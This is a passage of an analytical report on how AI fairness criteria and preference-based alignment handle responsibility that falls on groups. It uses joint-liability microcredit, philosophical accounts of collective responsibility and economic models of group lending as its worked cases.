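# Specifying fairness for AI when the moral unit is a group rather than an individual

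## The moral unit of a fairness rule

A fairness rule specifies which differences in how parties fare give someone grounds for complaint. It needs a moral unit, the person or group to which it assigns claims, burdens, responsibility or desert (what someone ought to receive, good or bad, because of what they did or are). In work on artificial intelligence (AI), the unit is usually the individual, or a category of individuals such as women or people over sixty. In some lending to poor people, however, a whole group answers for one member's debt, which makes this lending a good test of whether the usual fairness rules leave something out.

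Suppose five neighbours each borrow 100 from the same lender and owe 120. The terms include joint liability, so each borrower must cover what another fails to repay. One borrower spends her money on treatment for an illness in her family and can pay nothing. The other four pay 150 each, and the lender collects the full 600.

If the rule is about persons, we decide who has a complaint by comparing the five borrowers with one another. Four of them borrowed 100 and paid 150, while the fifth borrowed 100 and paid nothing. Each of the four lost 30 through an event she did not cause and could not have prevented. The four seem to have a complaint, though it is less clear against whom, since the fifth borrower did nothing wrong either.

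If the rule is about the group, nobody has a complaint. The group borrowed 500, owed 600 and paid 600, just as a group of five healthy families would have done, so the lender has treated like groups alike. A complaint could still arise if, for example, the lender charged this group more than the group in the next village, or refused it a second loan after it had paid in full.

### Group loans and informal credit

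A group loan is a loan to several people together, or to each of them on condition that they form a group. *Microcredit contracts, risk diversification and loan take-up* (Attanasio, Augsburg and De Haas, 2016) describes the strict version, in which the members of a small group are responsible for one another's repayments. If one member does not repay, the lender treats every member as in default, and all of them lose access to further loans.

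Ghatak and Guinnane (1999), in *The economics of lending with joint liability*, trace the practice to the credit cooperatives that Germans founded from the 1850s, of which there were about 19,000 by the First World War. The best-known modern case is the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, whose borrowers choose their own partners from the same village and form groups of five, a size the bank settled on by trial and error. Lenders like such groups because poor borrowers have no property to pledge, but their neighbours know who is working and who is in trouble, and can put pressure on a defaulter in ways that a bank cannot. Borrowers instead pledge social collateral, the relationships and standing they would lose by not repaying.

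Informal credit is lending and saving among people who know one another, without a bank or an enforceable written contract. Examples include a loan from a cousin and a savings club whose members pay into a common pot and take it in turn. According to Nairametrics' *World Bank* (2025), a press report on the World Bank's Global Findex survey, 24 percent of adults in low- and middle-income economies borrowed from formal sources in 2024 and 31 percent borrowed from family or friends, including 21 percent who borrowed only that way. Another 5 percent borrowed from savings clubs. Illness is a common reason to borrow. In the same economies, 19 percent of adults borrow for health purposes, but only 6 percent do so formally, according to the slides for the World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025).

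### Three roles of a unit

"The group is the unit" can mean that the group bears the burdens, holds the claims, or has the authority to judge. Lenders often give a group one of these roles but not the others.

Whoever loses when something goes wrong bears the burden. In the example, the group bears the loss only in the sense that four people each pay from their own money. A group can also bear a loss collectively, from a common fund. When Ghatak and Guinnane wrote, Grameen borrowers paid compulsory savings and a 5 percent fee on every loan into such a fund, which could in many cases cover a member's default.

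A claim belongs to whoever is entitled to something and may complain if they don't receive it. At Grameen Bank, two members of a new group borrowed first, and two more received loans only if the first two kept up their weekly payments and the group otherwise followed the bank's rules. Each woman had an individual claim to her own loan, but the condition on that claim was collective because it depended on how her partners behaved.

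Authority to judge is the easiest role to overlook. Somebody has to decide whether an illness in the family excuses a borrower, and for how long. In 1892 the credit cooperative in Leer, in the Münsterland region of Germany, gave several borrowers three to six months longer to pay. Its minutes record that one of them got the extension because he and his son had both been ill and the price of potatoes had been high. People who knew the family made that judgement, and the cooperative whose money was at stake backed it. The Juhudi scheme in Kenya, which Ghatak and Guinnane call unwise, worked differently. Its officials combined small borrowing groups into larger associations and, without giving members a say, made each one liable for every loan in the association, including loans to people she had no part in choosing.

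A group that bears burdens but has no authority is a moral unit only in a weak sense. The lender has spread a cost over several people, which hardly makes it the group's responsibility.

### Scoring models and preference data

Lenders use AI scoring models, which take what a lender knows about an applicant and estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender then approves applicants who score above some cut-off. A fairness criterion for such a model is a condition on its scores or on the resulting decisions, for instance that the lender approve men and women at the same rate.

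Most such models have one person per application. Kurniawan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance*, built a loan-approval model in which the applicant may be a group. The model learns directly which applications to approve, without the usual credit score. A group of size *M* borrows *M* units, owes *M*(1 + *r*) at interest rate *r*, and has a single outcome, either repaid or defaulted. For the five neighbours, *M* is 5 and *r* is 0.2, so they owe 6 units, or 600 at 100 per unit. They pay the 600, and the outcome is "repaid". That outcome does not reflect the illness or the four extra payments of 30.

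In the same model, fairness concerns approval rates. The lender can set a minimum rate for applications with a given attribute, such as being female, or aim for similar rates across attributes. People who share liability chose each other, but the fairness rule applies to a statistical group, a set of people who share a recorded attribute and may have no tie to one another. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) contrasts group-level criteria with theories of justice whose stock examples are individuals, and *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) weighs individual and group measures for a bank. In both papers, "group" means a category such as men or women, not people who are liable for each other's debts.

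The other relevant AI practice is alignment to human preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the problem of making AI systems act in ways consistent with human intentions, preferences and normative constraints. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to many such choices, then train the language model to give answers that score highly.

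Halpern and colleagues point out that this procedure treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Where people really do disagree, fitting the reward model amounts to preference aggregation, which combines many people's rankings or choices into one objective. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls the outlook behind it "preferentist", a term taken from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. This outlook assumes, among other things, that preferences adequately represent human values. To apply the method to the five neighbours, a developer would show many annotators two answers to whether the four should pay, and each annotator would choose between them without consulting the others. If the five had already met and settled the matter among themselves, their settlement would have no weight of its own and could affect the result only through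 the choices of annotators who happened to agree with it.

### What it takes to represent a community's rule

Whether these methods can "represent" group responsibility depends on what the word means, and it can mean at least three things. Under this report's working definition, which does not come from the literature, a method represents a community's rule if it states the rule, distinguishes it from rules with the same payments, and gives its verdict the authority that the community gives it.

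In the example, the rule is to divide any shortfall equally among those who can pay. The shortfall is 120 and four people can pay, so each adds 30.

Telling the rule apart from similar ones is harder, because several different arrangements end with four people paying 150 and one paying nothing. The Grameen Foundation's *Guidelines for Establishing and Operating Grameen-style Microcredit Programs* describe one in which a group should not have to pay for a defaulting member, though staff should encourage the others to help her out of solidarity. The manual reprints the bank's own statement that "there is no form of joint liability". In another arrangement, the help is itself a loan. Ghatak and Guinnane note that a member whose payment is covered by another typically returns the favour later. A lender could also do without groups. If it wants 600 back from five borrowers and expects one of them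 to fail, it can charge each borrower 150 for her own loan.

| Arrangement | Why each of the four pays 150 | If one of the four refuses the extra 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | She owes 120 for herself and 30 for her partner | She breaks the terms of the loan |
| Solidarity | She owes 120 and gives 30 | She is within her rights, though her neighbours may think badly of her |
| Help as a loan | She owes 120 and advances 30, which she expects back | She declines to lend |
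| Individual loans at a higher price | She owes 150 for herself | There is no extra 30; she defaults on her own debt |

Payment data cannot distinguish these four rows. To learn which rule the neighbours followed, someone would have to ask them or watch what happened when one refused.

Treating the verdict as binding is a further step beyond recording it. The five might agree that illness excused the fifth borrower, in a village where such a decision is final. A lender's software could store the decision accurately, including the rule and reasons, and still lower her score as a defaulter. It would then be using the decision as information about her, although the neighbours had meant it to settle the matter.

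### The argument and its weak points

The case against the usual methods has three premises:

1. Some communities assign responsibility and desert to groups.
2. A fairness specification should represent how the people affected assign them.
3. Individual-centred criteria and preference aggregation cannot do so.

Therefore those criteria and methods are insufficient.

The conclusion follows only if "represent" keeps one meaning throughout, and there is a real risk that it doesn't. If representing a rule just means stating it, the usual tools can do that, since a programmer can write "split the shortfall" in one line and annotators can vote for it. If it also means deferring to the community's verdict, the claim that the tools can't represent the rule looks much stronger, but it is no longer obvious that a fairness specification *should* defer. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our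 Flaws* (2026) objects to preference-based alignment on the grounds that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive societal dysfunction, so representing them faithfully may reproduce the harm. For example, a village can sincerely hold a widow to her brother-in-law's debts. The argument is most plausible under an intermediate meaning, where representing a rule means distinguishing it from other rules that produce the same payments.

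*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which is mainly about AI companions, makes a more sweeping claim that the tools fall short. It argues that optimising for preferences cannot represent relational ethics at all, because "relational obligations are not preferences". The premise is true but does not establish the conclusion, because preferences can be evidence of obligations, just as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. Annotators who believe that neighbours owe each other help will tend to prefer answers that respect this duty, and a reward model can learn that pattern. It is harder to determine whether the model has learned the duty or only the payments that go with it.

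A more basic doubt about the premise about communities is that people in borrowing groups may share costs without thinking that the group deserves anything. Insurance works this way: people who buy car insurance share the cost of a crash without thinking that the other policyholders deserved it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a view of insurance in which individual responsibility for an accident becomes irrelevant and people pool money to pay for expected losses.

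The five-borrower case fits this reading uncomfortably well. Suppose everyone knew in advance that one family in five would fall ill, with equal chances for each. Each borrower then had a four-in-five chance of paying 150 and a one-in-five chance of paying nothing, for an average of 120, exactly what she had agreed to owe. The five were equals from the start if we judge them by their prospects rather than their outcomes. The whole arrangement can therefore satisfy a rule about persons that never mentions a group with responsibilities.

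Attanasio and colleagues put the same thought into a model with two borrowers. Each has a project that succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the other's. Joint liability changes the result only when one succeeds and the other fails. A borrower has a chance of *q*(1 − *q*) of being the one who pays for her partner, which costs her some amount of well-being, *L*. She has the same chance of being the one her partner rescues, which preserves her good name with the lender and perhaps her social collateral, worth *K*. Subtracting her expected well-being under individual liability from that under joint liability leaves

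*q*(1 − *q*)(*K* − *L*),

so she gains from joint liability whenever *K* is larger than *L*. Blame and desert appear nowhere in the formula. When the economists turned to data from a randomised trial in Mongolia, they found that people who expected riskier projects were less keen to borrow, and that this effect was weaker in villages with joint-liability loans, as an insurance motive would predict. But a borrower who sincerely believed that her group answered for its members would also expect a rescue, and would also worry less about risk. The finding is compatible with both.

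Informal loans in northern Nigeria offer similar evidence. In *Risk and Insurance in a Rural Credit Market*, Udry (1994) found that what borrowers repaid depended on the lender's misfortunes as well as their own. Two households that share their risks have a clear reason to take the lender's bad harvest into account, though it is hard to see how that harvest could make the borrower more blameworthy.

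Illness is a poor test because nobody is at fault. Suppose the fifth borrower had gambled her 100 away. People who merely pool their risks have good reason to leave her to her debt, much as an insurer refuses to pay for a fire that the owner started. Those who hold the group answerable may think that the four still owe the lender the money, and that the whole group should be ashamed. The four might pay 150 in either case, if only to keep their access to loans, so the difference would show only in what they and their neighbours said about it.

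## Liability, blame and desert when the bearer is a group

If the fifth borrower gambled her 100 away and the other four covered her debt, a neighbour might say that the whole group was responsible. The neighbour could mean that the group had to pay (liability), that it had done wrong (blame), or that it had got what it deserved (desert). Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

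Liability is having to bear a cost, whether or not one is at fault. Blame is the judgement that an agent did wrong and is at fault for it. When the fifth borrower's family falls ill, the four who pay are liable but blameless. She is too, since she still owes her 120. If she gambles instead, she is to blame and the four are still only liable. Someone can also be to blame without being liable. A friend from outside the group who talked her into gambling did something wrong but owes the lender nothing. As for desert, the four might deserve thanks, or a cheaper loan next year, whether the cause was illness or gambling.

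Kelly (2018), in *Reparative Justice*, argues that a person can be at fault for a harm without the deeper culpability that would make retributive feelings appropriate. A compulsive gambler may be an example, since she is at fault enough to owe her partners their 30 each, but resentment might be out of place.

### Feinberg's four arrangements

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set out the ways a group can be responsible in a 1968 paper, which appeared in Russian as *Коллективная ответственность* (Feinberg, 2025). In the ordinary case, a person is liable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it, her conduct was faulty, and the faulty part of her conduct led to the harm. Many familiar practices drop some of these conditions. For example, a bonding company insures an employer against a dishonest new employee. If the employee embezzles money and disappears, the company pays, even though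 the fault is entirely his. In Feinberg's view, liability can pass to someone else but guilt cannot, because guilt consists in deliberately breaking a rule. Members of a joint-liability group are in the company's position, except that each member guarantees all the others and isn't paid a premium for it.

The simplest of Feinberg's four arrangements is liability without fault, in which a whole group answers for what one or a few members did. He thinks this reasonable where a group already has solidarity, meaning that its members share interests, are attached to one another and have a common lot. His example is Anglo-Saxon England, where a man's kin stood surety for his good behaviour. Later a group of neighbours took over this role, and each paid a fine if the group failed to produce an offender for trial. He defends the system for its time, but on conditions that modern life rarely meets: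 strong solidarity beforehand, no effective professional police, a rule that people expect as part of their way of life, and some control by the people held liable over those they answer for.

He wrote those conditions for criminal punishment, though notice and control seem just as relevant to debt. The Juhudi scheme meets the control condition poorly, because it made Kenyan borrowers liable for people they had no part in choosing. The five neighbours have more control, but only over some misfortunes. They may be able to keep a partner from gambling, but they can't keep her family from falling ill. The control condition therefore supports making them answer for the gambling more than for the illness, while insurance reasoning supports the opposite. A lender who makes the group cover every shortfall would need both justifications, since each covers only part of the contract.

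Feinberg's other arrangements involve fault. In some, every member has the same fault, but it leads only one of them to cause harm. For example, many people drink at a party and drive home, and one hits a pedestrian. The others were just as reckless but luckier, so Feinberg thinks that private people may condemn them as much as the one who hit the pedestrian, though the law should not punish them. In other arrangements, every member contributes to the harm, as when two men rob a bank with the help of someone who lends them a gun, a hired driver, and an uncle who hides them afterwards. The group's responsibility is then just the sum of its members' responsibilities.

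Sometimes a group is at fault even though none of its members is. In Feinberg's example, one armed man robs a carload of train passengers. Together they could have overpowered him, with perhaps one or two injuries, but nobody could fairly blame a particular passenger for not being a hero. The failure lay in the passengers' organisation, or their lack of it.

Responsibility for the bank robbery divides among the robbers and their helpers, but responsibility for the passengers' failure does not divide among the passengers. Even where blame divides, it doesn't divide like money, where a shortfall of 120 costs four partners 30 each but nineteen partners a little over 6 each. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes Michael Zimmerman's case of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If blame depended on causal contribution, each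 person could reduce her share by inviting more people to push. Zimmerman concludes that, with exceptions such as a coerced teenager, every participant is fully responsible. Feinberg and Larry May prefer to scale blame to each person's part, which seems right for the bank robbery, where the parts differed.

### Which groups can be agents

The train passengers had no way to decide anything as a group, but a company or a court can. Philosophers call an organised group that forms its own judgements and acts on them a group agent. Building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, counts anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue them, so even a thermostat qualifies. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must meet three further conditions. It must have moral agency, the capacity to judge its choices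 right or wrong and to be guided by those judgements. It must have the information relevant to those judgements, or reasonable access to it. It must also have free choice, with enough freedom and control to choose otherwise.

A group isn't necessarily responsible for a harm just because no individual can be fully blamed for it. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely sloppy about safety, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks a company can be responsible in such a case, but not merely because looking only at individuals leaves a gap in responsibility. Even if such gaps are undesirable, it doesn't follow that a group fills them, because morality may allow them. In a freak stampede where no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything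 wrong, nobody is responsible, and the crowd is too loosely organised to be held responsible either. Likewise, if a flood destroys everything the five neighbours own, the lender loses 600 and nobody is at fault.

List does not discuss borrowing groups, but his conditions are fairly easy to apply to them. The table covers a typical loan group, a savings club with rules and officers, and a lineage (people who trace their descent from a common ancestor).

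| Condition | Five borrowers under one contract | Savings club with rules and officers | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Doubtful, since they may have no way to reach a judgement as a group | Yes, if a meeting can ask whether a decision is fair and act on the answer | Only if a council or head can decide for it |
| Relevant information | Usually, since they know one another's affairs | Yes, from its accounts and its members | Patchy once members live far apart |
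| Free choice | Limited, since the lender sets the terms | Yes, over its own fund | Yes, if a council controls common land or money |

The savings club plausibly passes. The German credit cooperative in Leer plausibly did too when it judged that a sick borrower should have more time, recorded its reasons and acted on them.

The loan group is a borderline case, and the contract alone does not settle whether it is a group agent. Five women who each sign and pay when told take part at most in what List calls joint action, in which several people carry out a shared plan, such as moving furniture downstairs, and the individuals remain the agents. If the five meet every week, hear excuses and decide by their own rule whether a partner gets more time, they have become something like a small club. A lineage without a council is not a group agent, because descent gives its members a common ancestor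 but no way to make decisions.

List's free-choice condition requires a group to control its own choices, but does not require its members to have chosen to join. A lineage with a strong council could therefore meet the condition even if nobody in it ever consented to membership. A group that meets the condition is still not to blame for everything its members do. For example, a savings club does not gamble when one of its members does. The club might be to blame for its own actions, such as lending to her again after three warnings. In that case, List would also look for individual responsibility among the officers who paid out the loan, the members who authorised it and the founders who designed the rules.

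### Joint commitment

Members of a group that fails List's test may still say that "we" let the lender down. On Gilbert's (2011) account in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, they can mean this literally. Gilbert holds that people do something together when they are jointly committed to pursuing a goal as a body and enough of them act on that commitment. They can form a joint commitment without officers or voting rules, when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others and all of them know this.

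In Gilbert's example, Mary and Beth are out on a walk together. If Mary starts drawing ahead, Beth has the standing to rebuke her simply because they are walking together, and neither may abandon the walk without the other's agreement. Having the standing to rebuke someone does not always justify doing so. If Mary were so sensitive that a rebuke would make her seriously ill, Beth ought to keep quiet, though she would still have the standing to speak.

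The same is true of five neighbours who have told one another that they will repay the 600 together. If one of them gambles, the others can rebuke her as a partner who owed them better conduct, but they would do well not to rebuke the sick borrower. Their commitment to one another is separate from the contract, which binds them to the lender. Officials who merge groups on paper can make a woman liable for strangers, but she is committed to those strangers only if she and they have all expressed their readiness to be committed.

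Gilbert holds that a group is to blame if it did something horrible, was not forced to, and knew or should have known that it was horrible. In her example, Jack and Jim set a fire in a dry valley. Jack agreed only because he knew that Jim would otherwise attack him, perhaps fatally. He still agreed, so the two men set the fire together, but Jack may not be personally guilty. Gilbert concludes that a group's guilt does not imply that any particular member is guilty or innocent.

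This account covers only some of the cases in which neighbours say that a borrowing group should be ashamed of itself. If the five agreed to spend the money and default, they did wrong together. But if one of them gambled in secret, she broke the joint commitment, and it is hard to say what the group did wrong. Feinberg explains shame in that case better. People can feel pride or shame on behalf of someone they are close to, and he takes such feelings as a sign of solidarity, though they are no evidence of guilt.

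### Individualist objections

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to blame groups. In *Collective Responsibility*, Lewis (1948) considers it especially certain that nobody can be responsible, in the ethical sense, for another person's conduct. He argues that if responsibility were literally shared, praise and blame would fall on everyone alike, and we could no longer distinguish better conduct from worse. He treats what we loosely call one joint crime as several separate crimes. After a burglary, for example, the thief, the informant and the receiver of the stolen goods are each guilty of their own part.

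Lewis accepts collective liability as a practical device. A teacher who cannot find the culprits may punish a whole class, partly because the pupils can deal with the culprits in ways the teacher can't. A lender who relies on neighbours to put pressure on a defaulter reasons in much the same way. Lewis could therefore accept joint liability, provided nobody thought worse of the four for having to pay. His worry about losing moral distinctions applies only if a group's guilt is automatically every member's guilt, which List and Gilbert both deny.

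Narveson (2002), in *Collective Responsibility*, argues that individuals are the basic bearers of responsibility "because that is all there are". People often act because they belong to a group, but he would still allot responsibility in proportion to each individual's contribution. List replies that one thing can depend on another without being the same thing. A person's actions depend on her muscles but are not actions of her muscles. Likewise, what a group does depends on its members without being something that each of them does.

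Contributions are also hard to measure. Suppose a savings club votes nine to three to cheat its bank. No single vote made a difference, so a test that counts only votes that changed the result would clear all nine members. Narveson's view can survive this with a better test. List himself mentions one, which counts a contribution if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Seven votes were enough to carry the motion, and each of the nine is a necessary part of some set of seven. List has a stronger case in groups that answer several connected questions, because a reasonable procedure can then produce a verdict that no member personally supports. Five neighbours deciding whether to excuse a partner will seldom be in that situation.

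Another objection is that groups lack the experience that blame requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes Matthew Baddorf's version. He argues that anything with a mind must be phenomenally conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be it. Since groups are not conscious, he concludes that they have no minds and are the wrong sort of thing to hold accountable. List agrees that groups are not conscious but rejects the conclusion, because his conditions for responsibility concern judging, knowing and choosing, which a group's procedures can provide for. He thinks consciousness bears on whether something matters for its own sake. Since groups don't matter for their own sake, they should have rights only where this serves people, or perhaps animals. List thus combines group responsibility with normative individualism, the view that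 only individuals ultimately matter morally.

His reply is persuasive if blaming an agent means judging that it did wrong and demanding that it put things right, but weaker if the point of blame is to make the wrongdoer feel guilty. Gilbert describes collective remorse as a joint commitment to feel remorse as a body, which members can honour through apologies and repairs even if none of them personally feels remorse. A sceptic could fairly object that this describes people acting as if they were sorry.

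Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, would give up the demanding notion of blame. She grants that groups cannot act or intend in the individualists' sense, but she traces that requirement to the Kantian idea that blameworthiness is a fact about an agent's free will, independent of anyone's practice of blaming. Without that idea, she argues, we can ask whether groups produce bad things and whether we can blame them for it. This makes room for group blame, but the practice of blaming groups then needs a justification. If the justification is that it gets debts paid, group blame looks a lot like liability.

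### How a burden reaches the members

A penalty on a group burdens individual people, whatever the right account of group blame. Pasternak (2011), in *The Distributive Effect of Collective Punishment*, distinguishes whether a group is a proper target of punishment from whether it is right to burden its members because the group caused harm. Her example is the proposed academic boycott of Israeli universities. Someone could believe that a university, as an institution, merits condemnation and still doubt that its academics should bear the burden.

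Feinberg thinks that penalizing a group unavoidably harms its members, so finding the group at fault is not enough to justify a penalty. He would still ask about solidarity, notice and control. Gilbert suggests that it may often be best to pursue only the individuals who bear significant personal guilt. Where a measure that hurts everyone is justifiable, she wants every effort made to protect members with little or no guilt.

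When one member of a borrowing group defaults, each member's loss depends on how the lender responds. If the lender takes the missing 120 from a common fund to which the five contributed equally, each loses 24, including the woman who defaulted. If it collects equally from the other four, each of them loses 30. If it refuses the whole group a second loan, the loss depends on how badly each woman needs credit, and may be greatest for whoever has no relatives to borrow from. The group's fault, if it has any, is the same in all three cases, so we can't use it to decide which of them is acceptable.

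### What a group could deserve

A group that repays in full may seem to deserve a reward, which would also reach its members. Lewis would object that merit is no easier to share than guilt. A parent with no ear for music may be proud of a child who is a gifted musician, but does not acquire any musical merit from the child's talent.

A group might deserve something because of its members' joint effort. The five may have reminded one another of payments and covered for one another, achieving a result that none of them could have achieved alone. Narveson can accept this and still divide the reward by contribution. Suppose the lender refunds 60 because the group paid in full despite an illness. If the refund rewards the extra payments, the four who made them should get 15 each and the sick woman nothing. If the group as a whole earned the 60, she is one of the people who earned it, and how much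 she should get still has to be decided.

The other possible ground is a shared record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Peter French points out that some descriptions, such as "disbanded" or "lost the football game", are true only of groups. "Repaid all 600" is likewise true of the five together but of none of them separately. But a true description is not enough to ground desert, since a group deserves nothing merely for having disbanded. The record has to reflect something the group did, by List's test or Gilbert's. And if groups do not matter for their own sake, a reward has a point only if it benefits some member. So a group's desert seems best understood as a claim its members jointly hold because of what they did together.

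A change in membership complicates this. Suppose the fifth borrower leaves and a new woman takes her place. If desert rests on joint effort, the newcomer deserves no credit for past repayments. If it rests on the group's record, we also need to know whether this is still the same group. A savings club with a constitution can outlive any of its members, but five named signatories may stop being the same group when one leaves. If the group does survive, the newcomer gets the cheap loan because she is a member, though she did nothing to deserve it.

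A new member can inherit burdens in a similar way. Feinberg describes a philosophy department that made a promise to a student because two members had volunteered to supervise his dissertation. A year later one had left, the other had died, and nobody else was willing. Forcing the department to keep its promise would have put the work on people who had done nothing wrong. Gilbert allows that a person can join an existing joint commitment if she and the existing parties express their readiness, and that she then has the same standing as the rest. A woman who joins a borrowing group knowing about its old debt could therefore become liable for part of it, but she would not be to blame, since she had no control over what happened before she joined.

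People are born into a lineage long after the deeds for which it might be blamed. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports several attempts to connect them with those deeds. Farid Abdel-Nour appeals to solidarity and to pride in what one's ancestors did, and Linda Radzik to the benefits that people still draw from a past injustice. Janna Thompson objects that benefiting from a harm is different from causing it, though the entry allows that benefiting might make people responsible for prolonging the harm. Suppose a man bought land with a loan he never repaid, and his granddaughter now farms it. She did not default on the loan, but if she knows how he got the land and refuses even to discuss the debt with the lender's family, they can blame her for refusing.

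## How a joint-liability contract divides responsibility

Borrowers enter a joint-liability contract by choice, unlike the family they are born into. According to economists, making neighbours pay for one another gives them a reason to use their local knowledge and influence on the lender's behalf. This is a simpler explanation of the contract than the idea that borrowers who sign it regard the group's debts as their own, and the main models of such contracts do not include blame or desert.

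### Choosing a partner

Ghatak (1999), in *Group lending, local information and peer selection*, explains who joins with whom. Villagers know how risky one another's projects are, but the lender does not. In the simplest version a group has two members. Borrower *i* has a project that succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, yielding *R*ᵢ, and otherwise yields nothing. If it fails, she has nothing to pay with. If it succeeds, she pays *r* for her own loan, plus *c* if the project of her partner, *j*, has failed. Her expected payoff is therefore

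*p*ᵢ*R*ᵢ − *r**p*ᵢ − *c**p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ).

The first term is her expected return, and the second is what she expects to repay on her own loan. The last is what she expects to pay for her partner, which she owes only when she succeeds and her partner fails.

Everyone prefers a safe partner, but safe borrowers gain more from having one because they more often have the money to cover a partner's default. Suppose *c* is 50, a safe borrower succeeds with probability 0.9 and a risky one with probability 0.6. A safe borrower expects to pay 4.5 on behalf of a safe partner (50 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 18 on behalf of a risky one, so taking a risky partner costs her 13.5. A risky borrower expects to pay 12 for a risky partner and 3 for a safe one, so she gains only 9 by finding a safe one. She could offer a safe borrower free labour to partner with her, but it would be worth at most 9 to her to do so, and the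 safe borrower would need at least 13.5. Safe borrowers therefore pair with each other, and so do risky ones, which economists call positive assortative matching.

This sorting changes what each kind of borrower pays. Suppose half the villagers are safe and half risky, and the lender needs 108 back on average for every 100 it lends. If it could tell the two apart, it would charge safe borrowers 120 and risky ones 180. Since it can't, it must charge everyone 144 for an individual loan. With joint liability at *c* = 50, it can cut *r* to 133. A safe borrower who succeeds then pays 138 on average, including an expected 5 for her partner, and a risky borrower who succeeds pays 153.

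The difference matters if safe borrowers would give up their projects rather than pay more than 140. Individual lending would then drive them away, leaving only risky borrowers, who would have to pay 180. Joint liability keeps the safe borrowers in, and the risky ones are also better off at 153. In Ghatak's model, repayment and total surplus are never lower under joint liability than under individual lending, though some risky borrowers can be worse off.

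The contract thus puts a price on risk. When she succeeds, the risky woman pays 15 more than the safe one, though she may be risky only because her soil is poor. The extra payment is nominally for her partner's debt, but the amount depends on which partner she was able to get.

Ghatak assumes that villagers know one another's risks perfectly, that their projects fail independently and that the lender can enforce payment at no cost. *Joint Liability Lending and the Peer Selection Effect*, by Gangopadhyay, Ghatak and Lensink, adds that *c* can't exceed *r*, a limit that a later version of the theory had overlooked. If *c* were larger, a successful borrower whose partner had failed would do better to give her partner the money to repay, so that both appeared to have succeeded. A *c* of 50 is well within the limit.

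According to *Assortative Matching, Adverse Selection, and Group Lending* (2006), the pairing can reverse, with safe borrowers joining risky ones, when a lender refuses new loans to a group that defaults. Suppose access to the next loan is worth *V* to each woman, and the pair loses it only if both projects fail. A safe woman who takes a risky partner now loses a further 0.03*V*, while a risky woman who finds a safe partner gains a further 0.12*V*, because she fails more often and so relies more often on her partner's success. Once *V* is above 50, the risky woman can afford to pay the safe one enough to join her. The weak partner has then bought her place in the group, though an outsider might take the group for an act of solidarity by the strong towards the weak.

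### Watching a partner

Borrowers differ in type in Ghatak's model, but Stiglitz (1990), in *Peer Monitoring and Credit Markets*, makes them identical and lets each choose between a safe project and a risky one without the lender seeing the choice. The safe project is better on average, so anyone investing her own money would choose it. Someone investing borrowed money may prefer the risky one because the lender bears the loss if it fails. The lender protects itself by keeping loans small, since larger loans make the risky project more attractive in this model. Stiglitz asks what happens if each borrower also has to pay a set amount when her own project succeeds and her neighbour's fails.

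This example uses simpler assumptions than his. For a loan of 100, the safe project returns 200 with probability 0.9 and the risky one returns 245 with probability 0.6. A woman who owes 120 if she succeeds expects to keep 72 from the safe project and 75 from the risky one, so she chooses the risky one. The lender then cuts her own repayment to 117 but charges her another 30 if she succeeds and her neighbour fails. If both women choose the safe project, each still expects to keep 72, and the lender still expects to collect 108 per loan. If both choose the risky project, each expects to keep only 69.6. Two neighbours who decide together will therefore choose the safe project.

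The two neighbours would not both play safe if they decided separately. If one plays safe, the other can raise her own expected payoff from 72 to 75 by gambling, because her neighbour bears part of the cost. They therefore need to watch each other. Stiglitz assumes that the neighbours decide jointly, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that social sanctions would hold them to their decision. Ghatak and Guinnane reach a similar result in a model where borrowers choose how much effort to make. Joint liability changes nothing if each borrower chooses alone, but it raises repayment if they choose together, or if they can catch and punish a slacker easily enough.

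To get borrowers to watch one another, the contract moves risk from a bank to poor people, who are less able to bear it. Stiglitz shows that borrowers still come out ahead, through larger loans, but his proof covers only small amounts of liability. He also describes the members' dependence on one another as "artificially created". This makes the contract harder to justify on Feinberg's terms, because Feinberg thought collective liability reasonable where people already had interests in common, and here the lender creates the common interest by making them liable.

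Neighbours can also check excuses. A lender who hears that a crop has failed must either inspect the field or take the borrower's word for it. Ghatak and Guinnane point out that under joint liability, a partner who can see the field will pay if the story is true, so the lender needs to consider inspecting only when both women say they cannot pay. If each fails independently one time in ten, that happens to one pair in a hundred. The partner has only apparent authority to judge the excuse. The lender accepts her verdict because she is paying, and would be just as content if she paid without believing the story.

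### Making a partner pay

*Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) considers borrowers who could repay but may choose not to. Each borrower compares the cost of repaying with the penalty for default, which may include lost belongings, harassment by the bank and a damaged reputation. As *On the Viability of Group Lending when Microfinance Meets the Market* (Arnold, Reeder and Steger, 2013) describes the game, two partners each decide whether to contribute to the joint repayment. If only one chooses to contribute, she then decides whether to pay for both or let the group default, in which case both suffer the penalty.

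With 120 due on each loan, the results depend on how much each woman would give to avoid her penalty.

| What the penalties are worth to the two partners | Loans repaid under individual liability | Loans repaid under joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 120 | 0 | 0 |
| One below 120, the other between 120 and 240 | 1 | 0 |
| One below 120, the other above 240 | 1 | 2 |
| Both above 120 | 2 | 2 |

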